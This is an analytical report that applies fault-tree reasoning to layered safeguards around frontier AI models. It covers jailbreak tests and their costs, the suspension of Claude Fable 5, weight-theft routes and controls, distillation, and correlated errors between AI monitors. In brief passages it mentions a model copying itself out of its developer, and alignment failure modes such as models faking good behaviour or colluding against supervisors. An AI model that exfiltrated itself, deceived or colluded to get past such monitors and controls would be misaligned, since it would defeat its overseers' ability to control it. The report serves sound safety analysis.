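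FAR.AI's method was better suited to comparing developers because it ran the same attacks on every model. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model cost less than $300 to break. Breaking Grok's cybersecurity safeguards alone cost $24. Some of the jailbreak components came from public forums, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

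Cisco researchers reported another cross-model test in July 2026. According to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88 percent. An overall success rate for a chatbot does not show which layers failed, and five turns are too few to test whether monitoring would stop a persistent attacker.

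| Test | What the testers attacked | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refusal training and classifiers | Bans on real attackers |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | The safeguards for public use | Bans, and the strength of the final fix |
| FAR.AI, four models | The safeguards in place | Attacks by skilled people |
| Cisco, three chatbots | The chatbots' safeguards as a whole | Which layers failed, and bans |
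| OpenAI's refusal figures for GPT-6 Astra | Mainly the model's own refusals | Classifiers and monitoring |

Together, these tests show that one method can get past refusal training and classifiers across most of a domain. The effort required ranged from trivial to more than the testers were willing to make. The tests provide much less evidence about monitoring.

### Monitoring, bans and useful answers

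A bounty program invites attacks, so participants can keep trying after failures that might get an ordinary customer banned. In the test of the Sonnet 4.5 system, participants made about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. At that average rate, the finder would have made around 3,400 attempts. A criminal who tried the same on a monitored account would leave a record of thousands of suspicious requests before the first success.

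Monitoring can detect an attacker both while they search for a universal jailbreak and while they use it. A careful attacker can reduce the chance of detection during the search by spreading it over many accounts or buying a jailbreak that someone else found. If the attacker then needs only a few answers, the developer has little to notice. Evidence that a jailbreak defeats every layer must therefore show that someone kept access while using it for as long as it takes to cause the harm, which tests on a fixed set of questions do not show.

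OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 explains why the company relies on this layer against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to many steps, and frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. The hypothesis is more plausible for a novice, who needs help with everything, than for an expert who is missing one fact.

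The hypothesis also assumes that the attacker must beat the safeguards separately at each step. In an early test with scenarios of novel biological threats, OpenAI's safeguards missed 6.5 percent of the key prompts. If a harm took five such prompts and the misses were independent, all five would get through about once in 860,000 tries. A universal jailbreak removes that independence because the method that works at the first step will probably work at the others, which would leave bans as the main obstacle.

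The accuracy of the answers also varies from one jailbreak to another. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliably accurate answers, because someone who cannot check a scientific claim cannot recover from a wrong one. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard multiple-choice science questions. It scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other, while guessing would score about 25 percent. A novice relying on the second attack would get mostly wrong answers.

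Jailbreaks don't always reduce a model's performance, however. According to Penligent, the universal jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity, and they supported long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. For those jailbreaks, four of the five premises had good support within cybersecurity, and only the one about monitoring was unresolved. An analyst would report a cut-set order of two for the tested versions if monitoring could have stopped such an attack in time, and one otherwise.

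Fable 5 has another barrier because Opus 4.8, the older model that answers its flagged requests, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). An attacker who jailbreaks only Opus 4.8 therefore gets past some safeguards without gaining the abilities they were meant to protect.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

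The US government and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty program before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

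A different finding led to the withdrawal. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Department of Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic received the directive on the afternoon of Friday, June 12.

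The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought this was the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

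Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Its strategy was to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

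Anthropic's comparison with other models was a stronger argument than the absence of a universal jailbreak, because it addressed the harm itself. The absence showed that nobody had found a method that worked across many requests, but a narrow method can also cause harm if it defeats every layer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave an attacker nothing new, and the fifth premise failed.

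The government's reasons are harder to assess because the directive did not give details of its concern, but there is a reasonable case for caution. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Researchers found a gap within days of launch, despite thousands of hours of testing beforehand. The vulnerabilities Fable 5 found through this gap were easy ones, but it may also have been able to find difficult ones.

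Anthropic replied that its classifiers have a safety margin, meaning that they also block many requests that are probably harmless. In its view, the Amazon technique got only requests in this margin past the classifiers, and these involve routine defense rather than the dangerous abilities beyond it. The comparisons Anthropic described used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A stronger test would use the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find.

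The two sides can also be read as choosing different top events. If the top event is that Fable 5 does security work its classifiers should block, the technique alone caused it, so the cut set had order one. If the top event is a serious cyberattack that other available models could not have supported, the published evidence does not show that the technique would cause it. A regulator that acts on the first definition will intervene often because, as Anthropic concedes, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A regulator that acts only on the second has to trust someone's judgment about what a technique could make possible.

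The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also reported more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

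The 99 percent figure applies to one technique and does not measure how the classifier performs against variations designed to avoid it. FAR.AI's test, published four weeks after the return, is more informative about other attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity, which supports Anthropic's claim that broad methods take substantial resources to develop. It did not show whether the Amazon technique had been dangerous, because that technique was narrow and Anthropic had already blocked it.

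Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores. The Amazon technique would be rated 0 because, by Anthropic's account, it adds nothing to existing tools.

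None of the four scores records which layers a jailbreak defeats, so a jailbreak that monitoring would catch within an hour could get the same rating as one that monitoring would never catch. The draft comes closest to addressing cut sets where it allows a jailbreak's rating to be raised if it can be combined with other known jailbreaks to make the risk materially worse. Two such jailbreaks could form a cut set of order two, and a developer who rated them separately might not consider either an emergency.

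### How long a jailbreak leaves the system exposed

A developer can usually block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so a jailbreak that defeats every layer is a single point of failure only until the developer blocks it. The cut-set order then rises again. The system is exposed for a share of the year roughly equal to the number of such jailbreaks per year multiplied by the time each one lasts. Four a year that last five days each expose the system for 20 days, or about 5.5 percent of the year.

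The calculation assumes that the periods do not overlap. If they begin at random times and sometimes overlap, the figure falls slightly, to 5.3 percent. Counting exposure from when the developer learns of the jailbreak causes a much larger error, because exposure begins when an attacker first has a working method, which could be weeks earlier.

| Jailbreaks per year | Days before the developer learns of each | Days to fix each | Share of the year exposed |
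|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 percent |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 percent |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 16 percent |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 38 percent |

In the last row, cutting the repair time from five days to one would lower the exposure only to 34 percent, while halving the time before discovery would lower it to 22 percent. Developers therefore have good reason to pay outsiders for jailbreak reports. Anthropic opened a new bounty program for Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

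The count leaves out jailbreaks that nobody reports. A developer that fixed four in a year might have missed a fifth that left the system exposed all year. Keeping traffic for 30 days helps because once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can search those requests for earlier uses. It would probably miss uses more than 30 days old.

The number of jailbreaks per year is also not a fixed property of the system, as the failure rate of a pump roughly is. It depends on how hard people search. Suppose that one attacker starts looking for a new method as soon as the developer blocks the last one. The exposed share of time is then:

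exposed share = time to fix / (time to find + time to fix)

If each search takes one working day, in line with the six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5, and each fix takes five days, the system is exposed 83 percent of the time. If each search takes 100 days, it is exposed less than 5 percent of the time. This calculation assumes every search is equally hard, although a good fix should block related methods and make the next search longer. A fix aimed at one specific method may not, and AISI expected to find more jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had mitigated, which suggests this is a real concern.

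A system that is exposed for a small share of the time can still have a large chance of causing harm. A developer who blocks a jailbreak cannot take back the answers an attacker already has, whereas repairing a pump ends the danger from that failure. Suppose a system is exposed during four periods in a year, totaling 5.5 percent of the time, and a capable attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting what they need in each period. The chance that this happens at least once is about 34 percent. The share of time exposed is a better guide for harms that take months of help, because the fix interrupts the attacker's work.

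A developer that cannot fix a jailbreak quickly can take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 while it trained the new classifier. This ended the exposure at once, but every legitimate user lost access to the model for almost three weeks. It worked because everyone used Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic controlled. Taking a model offline does not stop someone who has a copy of the weights.

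## Whether one leaked model removes every layer

Most of the safeguard layers around a hosted model stay with the developer when someone copies the weights. The table shows what would happen to each layer for a model like Claude Fable 5.

| Layer | Where it operates | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Access vetting | The developer's account system | Gone |
| Input and output classifiers | The developer's servers | Gone |
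| Switching flagged requests to an older model | The developer's servers | Gone |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer's records and staff | Gone |
| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | The developer's servers, or newer weights | Never reach the copy |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present until the thief trains it away |
| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | The weights | Still acts |

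GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, similarly classes data filtering and post-training techniques as model-level safeguards, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level ones. A copy of the model's weights retains only the model-level safeguards. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would also have the less restricted Mythos 5, since the two share an underlying model.

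Of the four layers in the earlier example, a leak leaves only refusal training in place, and it is weak. Forkast, reporting on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, notes that users can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Retraining a much larger model costs more, but still far less than building one. An analyst should therefore normally treat the retraining step as certain, which makes theft a single point of failure for the developer's own layers.

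### Theft as the top event of its own tree

That conclusion treats theft as a basic event, W. But theft is also the top event of its own fault tree, which an analyst can substitute for W. The number of failures needed to cause the harm then depends on how many security failures a theft requires.

Anthropic has published more than most companies about protecting its models from theft. When it activated its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of the two sets it applies to its models, it said it had more than 100 security controls. Its February 2026 risk report describes ten of them, which the table groups by what a thief would have to do.

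| Step in a theft | Controls against it |
|---|---|
| Take over a suitable device | Employees' devices run only pre-approved software; only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights |
| Pass as an employee | Hardware security keys; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; rejection of privileged requests from unapproved networks |
| Get permission to reach the weights | A second employee must approve |
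| Move in from a less sensitive system | Separate network segments |
| Copy the files out | Limits on outgoing data; restrictions on where cloud systems can store weights; central monitoring for unusual activity |

Limits on outgoing data are the control most specific to AI, because they rely on the size of the weight files. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a figure chosen for illustration, copying them would take about 13 days, and security staff would have that long to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes weights easier to steal, so the original file size overstates the protection.

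A simplified theft tree for an outside criminal group has three basic events. The group takes over an authorized employee's device and account (A), a second employee approves the access (B), and the files leave the network before anyone stops the transfer (E). All three must happen for the theft to succeed, so the minimal cut set is ABE, which has order three.

The order is lower for attackers who already have some of these. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An insider who has to request access already has A and needs B and E. One with persistent access may need only E.

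| Attacker | Minimal cut set for theft | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with no inside help | ABE | 3 |
| Insider who can request access | BE | 2 |
| Insider with persistent access | E | 1 |
| State with a method that defeats all the controls (Z) | Z | 1 |

If each barrier independently stopped nine attempts in ten, the criminals would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and the insider with persistent access once in ten. B counts as a barrier only if the second employee really checks requests. If that employee approves every request, B is certain and the order falls by one.

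A state can lower the order without relying on a single method such as Z. It might find a separate way past each control, which would leave three events in the cut set. But if it has the money and patience to make each one nearly certain, they drop out of the count for the same reason that retraining did. An analyst could then call theft close to certain for any model such a state badly wants.

These orders are illustrations. Outsiders cannot work out the real ones, because a developer that published the details would be helping thieves.

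*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop. The report is still a useful reference for what "secure" means here.

| RAND level | Attackers | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
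| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Anthropic's stated aim falls slightly short of level 3. Its February report says the ASL-3 program protects weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The program excludes sophisticated insiders, state programs that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-scale resources or backing.

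Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) did not extend this protection. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the report's weight-security appendix lists the same ten controls and still excludes sophisticated insiders and states using new attack methods. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer meets that higher standard. The company redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers cannot tell which events in a theft tree are weak.

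Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, according to the same review. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Better AI is helping attackers faster than it is helping defenders. As a developer closes the easier routes to an unrestricted model, by checking customers more strictly or making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. An analyst who improved the hosted layers in the tree but left the probability of W unchanged would therefore overstate the benefit of those improvements.

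The theft tree should include the computing providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's safety policy, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. A provider's administrators or technicians may be able to reach the machines without passing through the developer's approval system. The tree therefore needs an OR gate with one branch for the developer and one for each provider, and the branch with the fewest barriers sets the minimum cut-set order. According to the essay, Anthropic committed to resisting corporate espionage teams at these providers but probably cannot.

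Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs can strengthen the provider's branch, because someone who controls the machine still cannot read them. RAND recommended this approach, known as confidential computing. It is not among the ten controls Anthropic lists.

The insider may also be an AI model. Developers now give models access to their internal systems to do research and write code, and Anthropic's February report lists a model copying itself out of the company as one way it might cause harm. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data also apply to a model working inside the network. But an AI agent that already holds an employee's permissions resembles the insider in the table more than the criminal group, so the tree should start with A already satisfied.

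### Safeguards that survive a leak

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold help that it is able to give. A developer can instead try to keep the model from gaining the ability, by removing dangerous material from its data before training. A thief then has to teach the model the missing material, which is harder than removing its refusal training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then attacking them with further training on such material. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 2,000 books. This was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after the main training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

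However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore adds an event, K, to the fault tree, in which the attacker supplies the missing knowledge, and the cut set for theft becomes WK. The need to supply that knowledge is a real barrier for a novice who does not know what to look for, but a much smaller one for a specialist with a good library.

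It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to frontier models, which are far larger and better at reasoning. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on a step in the design of viral shells for gene therapy and found that they outperformed specialized protein models, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. A model that can work out so much from general biology may be able to reconstruct some of what a filter removed. Filtering out enough general biology to prevent this would make the model worse for everyone, including vetted life scientists, whereas classifiers can treat those scientists differently from the public.

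Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make retraining fail. The developer typically simulates an attacker's retraining during the model's own training and adjusts the weights so that such retraining has less effect. If this worked reliably, the retraining event F would no longer be certain and the theft cut set would return to order two. The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* is discouraging, because the post-training safeguards it tested gave way after far less retraining than data filtering did. A thief can also retry as often as computing power allows, and nobody can ban the thief after a failed attempt.

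Moonshot applied data removal to a large current model in October 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material related to cyberattacks before it released the open-weight model. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that the removal covered both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws:

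| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3 percent |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. An attacker with the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test, so the removal lowers the attacker's chance of success but doesn't add another event that must happen before the safeguards fail.

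The effect was probably small because the company wanted to keep the model's coding ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding as writing the program, so removing material about attacks leaves much of the ability to find flaws intact. Dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts, which would make it easier to filter.

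Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of cyber capability, which is more modest than making the model safe. By its own test it succeeded, since the removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. If every developer of open-weight models followed that rule, none would deliberately set a new record, but the rule does not address capabilities that are already public.

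### Other routes to the same capability

A developer that protected its weights perfectly would still have to consider people who get the same help some other way.

Stealing access can be easier than stealing weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted forerunner of Mythos 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' traffic did not pass through the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests at the time. The stolen key therefore gave access to a strong model with fewer layers of safeguards than the public faced.

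Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. This was much better than a leak, but the two weeks before discovery mattered far more than the speed of the response. For a vetted customer's Mythos 5 account, the minimal cut set would have order two, consisting of credential theft and a failure of monitoring to catch the thief in time. If the thief needs only a few answers, the theft alone is enough and the order is one.

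Distillation copies some of a model's capabilities without taking its weights. According to the blogger's review, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at high-risk tasks such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. Forkast reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If 10,000 transcripts were spread over that many accounts, each would average fewer than one, and no single account would look unusual.

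Anthropic's main defense on Fable 5 is to give customers less to copy. It summarizes the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to rewrite many of the passages Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the transcripts. The measures clearly reduced how much those models gained in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to bypass them.

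The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes cases of misuse from December 2025 through August 2026, and the only one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation (Anthropic, 2026). People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official thought Washington saw it as the main reason they had caught up, while two people familiar with the companies called it one factor among several.

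Open-weight release has the same effect as a leak, except that the developer chooses it. Nothing has to fail, so W becomes 1 in the algebra.

| Route | What must fail first | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The security around the weights | No |
| Open-weight release | Nothing | No |
| Distillation | The distillation defenses and account monitoring | It can stop further copying but cannot recall the imitation |
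| Stolen access to a less restricted version | The protection of credentials, and usually monitoring | Yes, except for answers already given |

### How long a leak matters

A developer can usually block a jailbreak within days of learning about it, but after a leak it can investigate and warn people without being able to change the leaked copy. Constantin makes the same point about open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The risk of a leak therefore accumulates over time, unlike exposure to jailbreaks. If the chance of theft is 5 percent a year, the chance that a stolen copy is in circulation is 14 percent after three years and 40 percent after ten.

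A stolen copy adds less danger as that period goes on, because other developers publish models that can do the same things. AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder. In early 2025 its estimate was six to ten months. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, so on the current estimate an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about October 2026 and January 2027.

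After that, the top event "an attacker gets this level of help from some AI model" no longer requires any failure. Its tree has an OR gate with a branch for each model, and the branch for the open-weight model is certain. Perfect classifiers and secure weights for Fable 5 would make no difference to that event. These safeguards would still matter for anything that Fable 5 can do and the open-weight model cannot.

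The estimate is an overall figure, and the gap in a particular ability can be wider. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. The August review is less reassuring. It rates GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, as already equal in capability to Mythos 5, which had launched only two months earlier. If that is right, the lag in cyber ability is much shorter than AISI's figures suggest.

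A leak is therefore most harmful when the model is new. If a comparable model without safeguards becomes available to others six months after launch, a thief who takes the weights on launch day has six months of exclusive use, and one who takes them four months later has two. The danger begins before launch because the weights exist as soon as training ends, so a developer that keeps a strong model unreleased for six months gives a thief six more months. Weight security should be strongest for unreleased models.

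Safeguards that hold for only a few months can still be worth having if someone uses the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, two months before the public could use Fable 5, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. People who later download a comparable open-weight model can't exploit the flaws that were repaired before its release. But much of the world's software will not get repaired in six months, and AISI describes the growing cyber abilities of open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

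### What the attacker still needs

Stolen weights alone do not harm anyone. The thief also needs computers to run the model, the skill to use it and, for some harms, materials and laboratory work. If each of these is a basic event in the fault tree, theft is no longer a single point of failure.

Computing power is a weak barrier to an attacker who wants the model for private use. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $54 an hour, before allowing for the extra memory that a running model needs. A criminal group that could steal a frontier model could certainly pay this, so obtaining the computing power is close to certain and drops out of the cut set. But Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia could not profitably compete with OpenAI by serving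 a stolen model to large numbers of people, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

Skill is harder to count because an unrestricted model makes a novice more skilled, so the events "has the weights" and "has the skill" are not independent. A leak also removes the refusals and bans that OpenAI relies on to interrupt biological misuse, so anyone with a copy can keep asking the same question.

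The strongest part of the reply is that some steps are physical. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, whatever a model tells them. The table shows how the cut-set order changes with what an attacker still needs. G is obtaining a large amount of computing power, and L is completing the laboratory work.

| Harm from stolen weights | Minimal cut set | Order |
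|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack by a skilled group | W | 1 |
| Thousands of cyberattacks at once | WG | 2 |
| A biological attack | WL | 2 |
| A biological attack by a novice, with filtered training data | WKL | 3 |

But L would also belong in the cut sets for a jailbroken hosted model. It raises the order of both branches by one, so it gives no reason to worry less about theft than about jailbreaks. The developer also neither built nor maintains this barrier. G, by contrast, applies mainly to the leak, because a user of the hosted model runs it on the developer's computers.

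Governments may be able to make G less likely even after the weights are out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint, although Kratsios also alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States already restricts.

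## Models, data and settings that several layers share

Safeguards can fail together even if no one finds a universal jailbreak and nothing leaks, because developers often build several layers from similar models, train them by the same methods, run them under the same settings and have them look for the same dangers. A diagram of the layers does not show these similarities.

| What the layers share | Layers that depend on it | Effect on the order when it fails |
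|---|---|---|
| Similar models and training data | Refusal training, classifiers, AI monitors | Usually none, but the layers fail together more often |
| Training methods | The main model and any AI that supervises it | Can fall to one for the protection that training provides |
| A setting | Every layer it can disable | The disabled layers count as one, or as none if the developer disabled them on purpose |
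| The text they read | The main model and a monitor that reads its reasoning | The two count as one |
| A list of dangers | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and tests | Falls to one for a missing harm, if every layer relies on the list |

### Errors that language models have in common

Developers often use one language model to check another. If both were trained on similar data, the checker may miss a harmful request for the same reason that the main model failed to refuse it.

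In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both missed. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. Accurate models also tended to match each other, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

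Two 2026 studies found similar overlap in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

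A classifier can miss a harmful request only by allowing it, so figures for matching wrong answers don't carry over directly to safeguards. The relevant figure is how often every layer is wrong at once. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so all of them failed on 1.6 percent. As a rough calculation, if each model were a layer that could block a request by itself, all 15 together would miss 1.6 percent of harmful requests, against 9.5 percent for the best one alone. Adding just one model to the best one would cut its misses to 0.9 percent if the added model were equally accurate and fully independent.

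Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to two safeguards judging the same request. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they used probes to read the models' verdicts from internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

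The formula for two correlated layers explains why the gain was so small. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent instead reduces it to 6.8 percent. A developer who replaces an accurate checker with a weaker one from another company for diversity could easily let more false claims through. Using a different kind of layer is more promising, since Yang's fixed rules overlapped far less with AI judges than the judges did with one another.

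In Gorbett and colleagues' study, using probes to read a model's internal activity instead of its text did not make errors more independent. Two probes accepted the same false claim less often than two sets of text answers did (9.1 percent against 13.3 percent), but only because the probes were more accurate. The study compared probes with probes and text answers with text answers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier complement each other.

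They also offer a way to detect some shared errors without labeled answers. The developer gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, but it misses every case where both models consistently choose the false claim. Well-trained checkers would rarely contradict themselves, so the method would find few of their shared errors.

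Like other correlated failures, these errors leave the order unchanged unless a specific blind spot nearly always defeats both layers.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Overlap can also come from the way developers train models to behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer.
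- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has an AI judge the answers by written rules.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
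- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

The table shows which conditions could make each technique fail. "Cost" means developers will not accept the expense or loss of performance. "Capability" means AI becomes extremely able or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means models learn early in training to fake good behavior. "Collusion" means AIs cooperate against their supervisors. "Emergent" stands for emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely. "Checking" means judging work is about as hard as doing it. "Generalization" means good behavior in training turns into dangerous behavior elsewhere.

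| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
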